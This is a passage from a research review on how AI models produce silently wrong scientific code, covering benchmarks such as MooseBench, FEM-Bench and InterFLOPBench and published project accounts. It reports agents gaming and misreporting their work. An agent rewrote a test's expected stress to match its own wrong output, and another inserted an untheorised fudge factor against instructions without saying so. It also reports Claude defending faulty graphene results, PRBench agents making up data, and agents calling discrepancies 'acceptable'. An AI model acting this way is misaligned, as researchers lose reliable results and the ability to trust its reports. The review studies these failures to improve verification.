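In the main test, 41–60% of the runnable files differed from the expert's reference. Runnable files include those that had only started to solve or had shown no error after two seconds. Among files that ran to completion, the range was 39–56%, so this loose definition makes little difference. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, produced only nine and eight runnable files, too few for a meaningful rate.

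Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-6 Sol had the highest rate, 68%, and GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest, 30%. However, Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning off and took one answer per request, without letting the model test its file. The same models would probably do better with reasoning on. The study also has no figures for OpenAI's Astra models or Anthropic's Fable models, which are stronger.

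Of the 180 runnable files with violations in the main test, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. Some had several faults. Only seven had the correct physics and differed just in the region or time span. The number of wrong coefficients is surprising, because the models had instructions to copy every value exactly and never substitute 1.0 or another default.

All of these violations are specification errors, unrelated to rounding, step length or the solver. MOOSE can solve the wrong equations very accurately, with a small residual, a harmless condition number and an answer that stays the same on a finer mesh. A model that has learned to warn only about fragile numerics would therefore miss these errors.

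### Whether the violations change the answer

Some violations don't change the solution. If the rod has no heater, for example, its steady temperature changes linearly from one end to the other, whatever the conductivity. Song and colleagues therefore ran the files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the expert's at points they had chosen in advance. Only 120 of the 294 files gave a comparable solution. Of the rest, 92 failed, 29 covered a different region or time span, and most of the others had output that the researchers could not match to the expert's.

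Of the 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 differed from the reference by more than 1%. The median error was 193%, which is worse than returning zero everywhere. Of the 48 files that passed every check, only six differed by more than 1%, and the median error was about 0.004%.

The study comes closest to separating numerical faults from specification errors in those six files. Four were off by 1–3%. The other two were off by about 100%, although they contained the right equations. Both describe a substance that reacts as it diffuses, so its concentration changes within a layer about 0.3 mm thick. The models used mesh cells of 1 and 2 mm, which are far too coarse to resolve that layer. The experts' cells were even coarser, at 2.5 and 5 mm, so the reference solutions did not resolve it either.

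Of these 62 large errors, 56 came with a specification error and six did not, but that ratio probably doesn't hold for other scientific code. The verifier doesn't check the mesh, the solver's convergence or discretisation error, so it counts a file with both a specification fault and a numerical one as a specification error. If a model and an expert had chosen the same coarse mesh, their solutions would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the fault. The benchmark was also built to test whether models encode the right physics, with no special effort to include ill-conditioned or stiff problems.

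### How the researchers tested the verifier

The accuracy of the violation rates depends on the verifier, so Song and colleagues tested it by editing the experts' files. Of these edits, 962 did not change the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term into two that add up to the original. The verifier's verdict stayed the same for all 962, while a plain comparison of objects and parameters would have flagged 742 of them.

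Other edits changed the physics, for example by deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these 1,313 edits. It flagged 1,286 in the right place, marked nine as unresolved and could not reconstruct any equation for the other 18. The researchers also ran a sample of the edited files in MOOSE. None of the 77 harmless edits changed the solution, while 75 of the 80 comparable harmful ones did.

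This is strong evidence that the verifier rarely passes a wrong file, at least for single, clean changes to well-written files. False alarms are harder to rule out because the comparison is literal, so a correct file that uses different units or mirrored geometry counts as a violation. Comparing solutions revealed one false alarm, in which a model had rewritten an elastic bar problem as an equivalent diffusion problem.

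The verifier can also miss numerical fragility in steady problems because it doesn't check the starting guess. In a problem like the thin ruler under load, the guess determines which of three valid solutions the program finds. Song and colleagues exempted the guess on the grounds that it isn't part of the physics, after looking at violations that had made almost no difference to the solution. Without the exemption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have had 70 violations instead of 59.

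### When the verifier's report helps a model repair its file

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no expert file to check a model's file against, but the verifier can still compare it with the specification that the model extracted from the request. Song and colleagues tested whether models can use the resulting report to repair their files. Each model got one attempt, either with the report or with a simple instruction to review the file against the request and the specification. They scored each repaired file by the weighted share of checks against the expert's reference that it satisfied.

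When the models wrote their own specifications, the report raised the score of GPT-6 Sol by 0.024 compared with the simple instruction, but lowered those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Luna by 0.037 and 0.048. Files usually got worse because the model had misread the request when it wrote the specification but had written that part of the file correctly. The verifier then reported a mismatch, and the model changed the correct code to match the wrong specification. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse.

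For GPT-5.4, the average score was lower after repair with the report than after the simple review, even though more files ran (143 versus 138). Checking only whether the files run would have missed the damage.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the specifications in three steps. For all three models, the report improved relative to the simple instruction at each step, starting out worse and ending up better. A checker of this kind therefore needs a specification that doesn't depend on the model's first reading of the request. The model could ask the user to confirm a short list of equations, coefficients and boundary conditions before it writes any code.

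### Tests closer to numerical analysis

Other studies involve more numerical work, such as choosing a solver or programming a method from scratch. Gaonkar and colleagues, for example, also made a set of differential equations that only look stiff. A simple example of the idea is

y′ = −y − 1000 [sin(t + π/2) − cos t] y

The factor of 1000 suggests a very fast part, but sin(t + π/2) equals cos t, so the bracket is always zero and the equation is just y′ = −y, which calls for an explicit solver. With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 chose one for only 22% of the equations with a trigonometric disguise. With a prompt that included an instruction to simplify first and rough thresholds for stiffness, it chose correctly every time. Llama 3.1 405B went from 17% to 57%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B got every equation right with either prompt when its reasoning mode was on.

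This is encouraging, but the test is one-sided. Every equation in the set calls for an explicit solver, so a model that always answered "explicit" would get full marks. Wrong answers here are also fairly harmless, because using an implicit solver on a non-stiff equation mainly wastes time. The opposite mistake, such as using an explicit method with a fixed step on a stiff equation, causes serious trouble. A better test would pair each disguised equation with one that really is stiff.

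The main set of 1,000 equations is limited in a different way, because it excludes the problems most likely to be fragile. Gaonkar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the problems and solution code, then discarded any problem whose numerical solution missed the exact one by more than 1%, which gave them trustworthy reference solutions. The remaining problems are easy for newer models. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, came close to 100% without fine-tuning when the prompt included a worked example. The weaker models' errors include both badly derived equations and badly chosen solvers, and Gaonkar and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two.

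Finite element programs are harder for AI models to write. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 33 tasks from a first graduate course, comparing the output of each function they wrote with that of a correct one. In a single run, Gemini 3 Pro solved the most tasks, 29, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 28. GPT-5 solved 22 and Llama 4 Scout solved six. When the leading models attempted every task five times, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29 tasks at least once but only 16 every time.

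Three of the tasks were not solved by any model, and all three depend on the same piece of knowledge. To predict when a frame will buckle, a program needs a matrix that describes how the load changes the frame's stiffness. Nine of the ten models completed the buckling analysis when the researchers supplied all the supporting functions, including this matrix, but every model failed when they supplied none. The models got the matrix formulas wrong, which is again a specification error; these formulas are less standard than those for ordinary stiffness. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues sort failures into missing knowledge, parts combined wrongly and careless implementation, so they don't count rounding or solver faults separately.

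Hamdi's study of November 2026 extends this work to newer models and harder tasks, such as permanent deformation and vibration. Each of the 15 models attempted each of the 17 tasks five times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, getting 87.1% of its attempts right without running any code. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%. These models used high reasoning settings and received very detailed descriptions of each function, which may explain much of the difference from MooseBench's results.

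Wrong numbers also make up a larger share of failures as models get better at writing code that runs. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on writing quantum-computing programs for problems in physics, chemistry and optimisation. Each program's output had to match a conventional solver's. If it didn't, the model saw its program's output and tried again, up to ten attempts in all. For a simple model of a magnet, the average success rate rose from 30% on the first attempt to 88% by the tenth. For the energy of a hydrogen molecule, it rose from 13% to 29%. For interacting electrons on a lattice, it was still below 3% after ten attempts.

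DeepSeek-V3.2 failed mostly because it did not return usable code. GPT-5.2, the best of the five models, failed only 43 times on the hydrogen molecule, but in 39 of those cases the program ran and gave a wrong number. On the electron problem, three quarters of its failures were timeouts. Baresi and colleagues count any wrong output from a running program as a "numerical error", so their figures include wrong equations and mishandled parameters as well as inaccurate computation.

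They also found that showing the model the correct answer made no significant difference. But in both versions of the experiment, the conventional solver determined whether the model had to try again, and a developer without one would not know when to stop. The finding therefore doesn't support their suggestion that developers without a reference solution may still get correct programs after a few rounds of feedback.

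### Agents that check their own work

In Hamdi's study, six models worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. Across two setups and 1,020 runs, they submitted correct code in 677 runs and wrong code in 249 (about a quarter). The other 94 runs ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent reached a limit on tokens or time.

To find out why the agents' own checks had missed the faults, the researchers gave three other AI models the full record of each of the 249 runs, the correct code, and a list of six ways in which checking can fail. The three models disagreed in 145 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided those. A run could have several failures.

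| What went wrong with the checking | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric matrix and similar properties as proof that the method was right |
| Same error in test and program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
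| Test altered to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a wrong one that matched its output |
| Program altered after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula and submitted it without testing again |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

These categories describe the tests, so they don't show how many programs had numerical faults and how many had specification errors. They do suggest what to look for when an agent reports that its tests passed. A wrong program can easily produce a symmetric matrix or a small residual.

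Writing correct code is also a rather different skill from recognising wrong code. Both finite element studies asked models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. In Hamdi's study, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at writing code, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Among the older models in *FEM-Bench*, GPT-5 led with 73.8%. Some of the faulty programs in *FEM-Bench* solve a linear system without checking for ill-conditioning, which is very close to the kind of fault a warning should catch, but the overall score combines them with swapped formulas, wrong signs and programs that return random numbers.

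Hamdi's study also tested separate agents for programming and testing. The tester could run the program but not see its source code, and only the tester could approve it. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 6 of 85 programs were wrong, compared with 15 when Astra worked alone in a single pass. With the roles reversed, 10 were wrong, compared with 11 for Fable alone. The improvement was much larger for Astra, but the comparison favors both pairs because they could run code and revise it.

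In one run, Fable's first program matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹, but Astra found that it failed under other loads and on other meshes. Fable had to correct two formulas before the program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the final evaluation.

Longer tasks give agents more chances to accept bad output. *PRBench* tests agents on reproducing 30 physics papers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering what the instructions required but only 21% for the accuracy of its data, and 34% overall. No agent fully reproduced any paper. When a run produced wrong output or none, agents seldom traced the cause, and some made up data to fill the required output files. The scores do not separate wrong formulas from inaccurate computation. GPT-5.3-Codex is several generations old, so current agents would probably score higher, but the 249 wrong submissions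 in Hamdi's study came from newer models.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Some failures in studies like these are correct answers that the benchmark rejects. SciCode, a widely used test of scientific programming, splits research problems from physics, chemistry, biology and other fields into steps. By mid-2026 the best models all scored around 60% on the steps, and new models did no better than old ones. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked all 65 test problems and found that faults in the benchmark explained much of this.

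They corrected 262 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct solution to fail, and dropped one problem that had no unique answer. Those 192 defects affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems. They then ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy on the steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and the share of complete problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 120 of 287 steps on the original version and five on the corrected one.

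The most common defect, with 77 cases, was a convention that the problem never stated. One task asks for a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as a product of two matrices, Q and R. Reversing the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are right, but the benchmark accepted only one. In 33 cases the reference answer was wrong. Thirteen tests had tolerances that were too tight, and the target in one of these was only rounding error, so a program could match it only by making the same rounding errors. Eight defects let wrong programs pass instead of rejecting correct ones.

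Part of the improvement may come from easier questions, because many corrections add information to the task. Hu and colleagues say they added only what was needed to make the problems well-posed. The high scores also depend on background notes that experts wrote for each problem. Without them, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95% to 83% on the steps and from 91% to 66% on complete problems. Some of the remaining errors resemble those in MooseBench. One problem specifies an unusual form of the equations, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook form without saying so.

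Song and colleagues had to correct 38 reaction terms in 34 of MooseBench's 220 reference files before the final count. Comparing computed solutions doesn't protect against any remaining errors, because a wrong reference file also produces a wrong reference solution. But faulty references can't easily explain why GPT-6 Sol had 97 violations and GPT-6.1 Terra only 40, since both models were compared with the same files. Solving every reference problem again on a finer mesh would be an easy way to check for numerical faults, and it would have exposed the two reaction problems that neither the models nor the experts resolved.

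## Wrong numbers in real research projects

Benchmarks come with reference solutions, so the people who run them can tell which programs are wrong. In a research project, someone has to suspect an error before anyone looks for it. Several researchers who used AI agents for their own work in 2026 published detailed accounts of the errors they found, including why the results looked right and how the agent responded. Most were specification errors, but a few came from rounding or from a calculation that stopped too early.

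### A simulation in which methane disappeared

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. It can be made by passing methane over copper foil in a hot tube, where the methane breaks down and leaves its carbon on the metal. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a simulation of this process by a researcher who had studied electrical engineering but had no training in fluid mechanics and had never used the simulation software MOOSE. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the input files. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, none of the files produced a run that converged. Building the simulation in six stages, starting with the temperature and ending with the growth of the graphene, worked better.

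One error was in the term for how the moving gas carries methane along. It should be ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the methane's share of its mass. The symbol ∇· stands for the net flow out of each point. Both assistants instead used ∇·(uY), without the density. If there is no reaction, Y should be the same everywhere, and the two terms become:

∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

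∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u ≈ 100 Y per second

The correct term is zero because the total mass of gas is conserved. The other term is nonzero because the gas expands about fourfold and speeds up as it warms from 300 to 1273 K. The program treats the remainder as a loss of methane.

This false loss appeared around the hot copper, where a real reaction would use up methane. At first it was less than 1%, but an attempt to suppress it by effectively removing the flow term increased it to about 73% of the inlet value. The study's appendix instead attributes the 73% to the original wrong term. The simulations converged, and the study mentions no warning from either assistant.

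A simple way to detect the error is to switch off the reaction and compare the methane at the inlet and the outlet. If they differ by more than 0.01%, something is wrong with the transport equation. The test requires only a special case with an obvious answer, not a reference solution for the full problem.

In another error, GPT used an inlet velocity of 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The correct value is for gas entering a one-inch tube at 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure and 300 K. The same calculation gives 14.6 at the furnace temperature of 1273 K, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature, although the study doesn't give the number's source. The check at that stage required the gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice the inlet velocity, so it could pass with any inlet velocity. The error survived 13 more prompts,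 though a hand calculation would have caught it immediately.

### An agent that defended its results

In the last stage, carbon gradually covers the copper. Deposition should slow as the bare copper runs out, so its rate contains the factor 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction already covered. Claude's first version left this factor out. In its second, a reaction had no effect on the gas, and a mole of carbon weighed 12 kg instead of 12 g. In the third, the coverage reached 98.5% within half a second.

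Dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer (6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre) by the deposition rate gives a rough formation time of minutes, rather than half a second. The study puts the error at a factor of about 200 and attributes it mostly to a density formula that Claude had written upside down, though it isn't consistent about the cause.

Nothing in the solver's output looked wrong. The coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was accurate almost to rounding error. Claude attributed the results of all three versions to a low Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction rate to the rate at which the gas supplies fresh methane. When this number is low, the reaction hardly changes the gas, so a level methane curve would be normal. When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated the argument, then expanded it, then reworded it. The researcher found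 the errors only by checking the equations, units and code by hand.

GPT gave the same explanation in two other runs, where a faulty density formula had reduced the deposition to almost nothing. The models wrote a lot about the suspicious results, but all of it was reassuring. This is more awkward than silence for anyone training a model to give warnings.

The last stage took far fewer prompts when the researcher turned published literature into four direct instructions, one of which gave the correct transport term. The number fell from 23 to 2 with GPT (a 91% drop) and from 11 to 4 with Claude (64%). These figures probably overstate the benefit, because a single researcher built every version and the instructions ruled out mistakes the assistants tended to make. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee a correct model, since all three versions that Claude defended came from the run with literature.

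### Passing the tests for the wrong reason

An agent can also make a wrong program pass its tests. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 57 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program provided reference values for nine curves. The agent fixed 10 of the 15 recorded problems by itself, including wrong units and incomplete formulas.

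The agent then spent 33 sessions on six curves with errors of 8–86%. It kept adjusting coefficients, but the program's design could not represent the physics, so each change improved one curve and made another worse. Asking the agent to reconsider the design didn't help. Nguyen then pointed out that a damping effect depends on the direction of the line of sight, and the agent rewrote the calculation in one session. The failure took a long time to fix, but it wasn't silent, because the tests kept failing.

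The next error was harder to see. Two curves were still off by 1–2%, so the agent added a factor α to a correction term and tried values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change. Nguyen's written instructions banned "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as an ordinary free parameter and didn't mention that it might violate them.

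Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from the reference program. The agent confirmed that it came from neither. Setting α to zero pushed some errors above 1%, a sign that α was hiding a fault elsewhere. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no tuned number. Nguyen expects that α = 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for other values of the cosmological parameters, but doesn't report how wrong. The project included tests at other values, but they were not what exposed the error.

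The agent's answer to Nguyen is very different from Claude's defence of the graphene model. Nguyen's question had a factual answer that the agent could look up, while the graphene researcher asked about a result that looked odd. Two cases are too few to prove that the type of question made the difference, but a checklist requiring a source for every constant would take very little effort.

Checking only some of a program's outputs can miss errors in the rest. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report published by OpenAI in July 2026, contains several examples. In it, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected accounts of eight projects, mostly in biology, from the people who ran them. In one project, GPT-5.2 rewrote parts of bayesm, a statistics package, in a faster programming language. The package's samplers draw thousands of random parameter values, choosing a value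 more often the more plausible it is given the data. The rewritten samplers agreed well with the originals, but two extensions contained errors.

One extension added a sampling method that needs each parameter's variance to choose suitable step sizes. The agent's function returned one divided by the variance instead. In a model whose parameters all varied by about the same amount, the sampler compensated by changing its overall step length, and the averages came out right. In another model, one parameter varied about nine times as much as the others. It should have had the largest steps but got the smallest, so it barely moved. Standard convergence checks caught this by showing that 16,000 draws contained only as much information about that parameter as 224 independent ones.

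The same extension had a second fault, which biased a measure of how parameters vary together but left the averages within tolerance. To find it, the researchers chose a true parameter value at random, simulated data from it, ran the sampler and noted where the true value ranked among the draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct sampler gives every rank about equally often, but the ranks from this one were uneven.

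The other extension's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original program's. Yet for 11 of 14 coefficients, the average was off by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Constant shifts and changes of scale don't affect correlation, so a program that doubled every prediction and added five would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the original.

An agent's own review can miss errors too. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the properties of protons and other particles on a grid of points in space and time. The agent combines GPT-5.4 with expert notes and a separate algebra tool. On 63 of 70 tasks, its programs matched code written by experts to about 12 decimal places, and on three more they differed only in a sign convention.

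The other four programs passed the automatic checks and completed a test run but gave wrong numbers. All four concerned baryons, particles made of three quarks, whose calculations require combining many indices and signs correctly. One mistake can produce a plausible-looking curve. Only the comparison with expert code exposed the errors. When Gao and colleagues used the agent for a quantity that nobody had calculated before, they checked it against a separately written program.

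### Rounding, truncation and false convergence

The cases so far mostly involve wrong formulas, but a mathematics project provides clearer examples of numerical faults. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) presents Padhi's work with Claude on problems about counting arrangements and finding winning moves in a game. Claude proposed the proofs and wrote all the code, which Padhi ran.

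One program looked for an exact relation by filling a matrix with numbers and searching for a combination of its columns that adds up to zero. Claude had used floating-point division, and this ruined every entry. A small matrix shows how little error it takes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Column 1 is ten times column 2, so 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 1 should be zero. In double precision it is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a program that requires an exact zero will find no relation. Padhi's program likewise reported that no solution existed, no matter how large the search was, and its output looked exactly like a genuine negative result.

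Another program set too low a limit on the degree of a polynomial, which corrupted a sequence from about the 104th term onwards. The early terms matched known values, so the error became visible only when Padhi fitted a formula to the complete sequence. A third program, which tested a formula, dropped the fractional part of some coefficients and so rejected a correct formula.

The project's most instructive numerical error concerned a constant C, the limit of a sequence A(N) that approaches it slowly:

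A(N) = C (1 + a₁/N + a₂/N² + …)

The combination (N + 1) A(N + 1) − N A(N) removes the a₁/N term, and repeating the procedure removes the later terms one by one. With data up to N = 110, six rounds gave 0.5212860373. With data up to N = 500, 28 rounds gave 0.52128605909, so the earlier value was wrong from the eighth digit onward.

The early estimates seemed to have settled, but they would have kept rising slowly for another twenty rounds. The home-made solvers that stop when two successive guesses barely differ have the same problem. Padhi noticed the error in the constant only after recalculating it from scratch, and then confirmed the new value with a second method based on different assumptions. A good warning with the first value would have been: "The estimate was still rising after six rounds, so the last few digits may be wrong. Repeat the calculation with more terms."

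### Comparing results and reading code

Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known quantity caught every error in the project's list and that inspection caught none. This is a strong argument for reference solutions, but it doesn't show that reading code is useless. Padhi had taken only one university mathematics course, multivariable calculus, and was poorly placed to spot mistakes in research-level work.

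In other projects, though, people had to read the code to find the errors. James Ferguson, a contributor to OpenAI's field report, used an agent to write a data compression library called svb. The agent repeatedly tried incorrect simplifications and wrote invalid tests that passed. Ferguson caught these errors by reading the code after every round. The graphene researcher also needed a line-by-line audit, though a suspicious number had prompted it. Comparing results with a reference is probably the better first step where one exists, and reading the code becomes more important when the agent has written both the program and its tests.

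Agents sometimes notice a discrepancy and dismiss it instead of reporting it. Philip Ewels, another contributor to the field report, used an agent to combine 15 quality-control tools for genetic sequencing into one program. The failures were usually small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost never crashes. Ewels says the agent was nearly always aware of these differences, though he gives no count, and that it called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" as it tried to finish the task.

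The check can be wrong, as in Padhi's case of the missing fractions. In another of the eight projects, an agent was writing a program that inserts mutations into genetic data. A test raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent changed the program, which was not at fault. Similarly, models changed correct MOOSE files to match their own misreadings of a request.

Agents did very well when they had an exact target. HI.SIM, a program that simulates genetic sequencing data, ran 31% faster after OpenAI's models made two rounds of changes, without a byte of its output changing. The work needed essentially no human help after the initial prompts. Two coding agents also moved MHCflurry, a widely used immunology program, to a different machine-learning library, changing nearly 10,000 lines of code. The new version's predictions matched the old one's to within a very small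 tolerance on 315 test cases.

Even there, the contributors describe many subtle errors along the way and extensive human questioning. In particle physics, *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) reports that agents are extremely effective at calculations that split into steps, each with a verifiable check. Once an agent had completed one such calculation, similar ones took only hours, including the checks.

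### Discrepancies in published economics

Human researchers make computational mistakes too, and economics allows a large comparison because its leading journals require authors to publish their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had an AI model rerun 4,452 of these packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

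A discrepancy here is a mismatch between the published findings and what the AI model obtains from the authors' data and code. It does not mean the article's conclusion is wrong. A mismatch could also come from a missing file, a newer software version or a mistake by the AI model. The headline count does not separate small mismatches in an appendix from ones that change the main result. Schwartz and colleagues say the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles.

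Smaller studies seem more reassuring. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* covers 110 articles and finds that more than 85% of their published claims were computationally reproducible. This may not conflict with the previous result, because it counts claims rather than articles. If an article made ten claims, each with an independent 85% chance of being reproducible, the chance that at least one was not reproducible would be about 80%.

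*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes another AI workflow, which fully reproduced 87% of 92 studies, and attributes the failures to incomplete data and code rather than computational instability.

One result in the economics study is closer to numerical fragility. For 1,908 articles, Schwartz and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out a single unit of the data. In 963 of them, this changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. The calculation may be correct, as with the two nearly parallel lines, but a reader would want to know that the answer depends heavily on one unit. A model that has just run such an analysis could easily do this test and report the result.

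The economics figures don't show whether people or AI agents make more errors. The articles had been through peer review, whereas most of the AI errors came from drafts that someone later corrected. The mismatches also have many causes, and nobody has sorted them into the same categories as the errors in AI-written code.

### Why these cases can't provide an error rate

The AI projects are good evidence of how errors arise and escape notice. One example is enough to prove that a program can conserve mass almost perfectly and still grow graphene 200 times too fast, or that a tuned constant can satisfy nine tests at once. Developers can turn each example into a test for a model.

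These accounts are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Published accounts can't include errors that nobody found, and those are the most dangerous silent failures. Researchers are also more likely to write up projects that eventually succeeded. Li and colleagues did not repeat every measurement in the eight projects. In CLAX-PT, Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the project provides no fair count of good and bad decisions by Nguyen or the agent. The rate of four failures in 70 lattice calculations applies only to one specialised agent and one set of tasks.

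The accounts are weakest on what the models said. The graphene study records Claude's arguments in detail, but most of the other accounts mention an agent's comments only when they were memorable, and Nguyen's session transcripts had been deleted before anyone could audit them. A project that kept every message, including the warnings that turned out to be right, would be much more useful for training.

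## Whether models recognise fragile numerics when asked

A model must be able to find a numerical fault before it can warn about it, and asking it directly tests whether it can.

### Naming the fault in a short program

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterFLOPBench, a test built from 90 small C programs and 1,130 sets of inputs. The model reads the source code and the inputs but can't run anything. For each set of inputs, it has to name the faults that occur or answer that there are none. The same program can be sound for one set of inputs and faulty for another. For example, one program computes log(cos x − y). With x = 0 and y = −0.5, this is log(1.5), which is fine, but with x = 0 and y = 1.5 it is log(−0.5), which has no real value.

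| Fault | What happens | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The program tests whether two floating-point numbers are equal | 249 |
| Cancellation | It subtracts two nearly equal numbers | 208 |
| Overflow | A result is too large to store | 152 |
| Underflow | A result is too close to zero to store with full precision | 93 |
| Division by zero | It divides a nonzero number by zero | 70 |
| Not a number | An operation has no valid result, such as 0/0 | 55 |

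Some samples have several faults, and 480 have none.

The benchmark scores models with F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faults the model named correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of faults it missed. If 100 samples contain a cancellation and the model reports 80 cancellations, 60 of them correctly, then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40, so F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. F1 doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed faults. A model could score 0.61 by catching every cancellation while more than half of its reports were false, or by raising no false alarms while missing more than half of the cancellations.

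Averaged over 17 models released between October 2023 and February 2026, F1 was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. A division by zero is often visible in the code, but cancellation depends on the values, so the model has to work through the arithmetic. Models also tended to overlook overflow in the middle of a calculation. For example, √(x² + y²) should be about 10²⁰⁰ when x is 10²⁰⁰ and y is small, but x² is already too large to store.

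The averages include some old and very small models. The best recent models, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Qwen 3.5 27B from Alibaba, scored above 0.90 overall, and their scores varied less between faults. The study didn't include current frontier models, but they would probably do at least as well, because both of these open models are much weaker.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Qwen 3 32B scored 0.67 when the prompt only named the faults, 0.86 when it also defined them, and 0.89 when it also required an explanation for each answer. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35, 0.44 and 0.63 on the same three prompts. With definitions alone, Gemma reported far too many comparison faults, and requiring explanations reduced these. All the main results use the third prompt, which gives the model six well-defined faults to look for. Someone who asks for a heat simulation supplies no such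 list, and these results don't show whether models would give a warning without one.

Taldir and colleagues also planted a fault in a realistic program, the physics code LULESH, and gave the complete file of about 60,000 tokens to three generations of Gemini Flash. In the easiest version the fault was (a − a)/(a − a), and all three models found it. In the hardest version it was (a + b)/(c + d), where earlier calculations made both sums zero. Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 got this right too, but Gemini 2.0 noticed only the zero in the denominator and called it a division by zero. These results are encouraging for long files, but they cover only one fault, and a blatant one. The published listing also has the comment "injected bug" directly above the fault, which would have made the test easier if the models saw the comment.

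### Faults missing from the answer key

The benchmark's correct answers come from FPChecker, a tool that monitors each operation while a program runs. At first, gpt-oss-120b disagreed with it on 86 samples. Taldir and colleagues checked these by hand and found the model was right on 28. FPChecker had missed invalid arguments to library functions such as the logarithm, tests for whether two numbers are unequal, and cancellations inside a combined multiply-and-add instruction. The researchers changed the programs and compiler settings so that FPChecker would catch these cases.

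They deliberately left two other mismatches uncorrected. First, FPChecker reports a cancellation even if the final result is unharmed, and a second tool, which compares the output with a high-precision calculation, showed that this was true of most of the cancellations. Second, the benchmark labels inaccurate results "no error" if no operation counts as a fault, even where the result has lost 26 bits or more of its accuracy. For example, when a program computes log(1 + x) for x = 10⁻¹⁶, the sum rounds to 1, so the program loses every digit and returns 0 instead of 10⁻¹⁶.

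A model that points out the problem with log(1 + x) therefore loses points for a false alarm, even though numerical warnings are meant to catch this problem. Taldir and colleagues say that models tend to side with the second tool in such cases, so the published scores slightly understate their ability. For training, it would be better to label each sample by whether its output is accurate. Otherwise a model would learn to warn about harmless subtractions and ignore inaccurate logarithms.

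### Finding bad inputs and better formulas

A model that understands why a formula is fragile should be able to find inputs that break it and rewrite it so that those inputs no longer do. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expression in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Gulzar and Sundararajah, 2026) compared language models with established non-AI tools on both tasks.

In the first task, six models each had an hour per function to find inputs that produced the largest possible relative error in 21 functions from numerical libraries. After each attempt, the model saw the best inputs so far. The comparison tool was FPGen, which treats the inputs as unknowns and searches systematically for values that produce large errors. FPGen found larger errors on nine functions, the models did on another nine, and the results were about equal on the remaining three.

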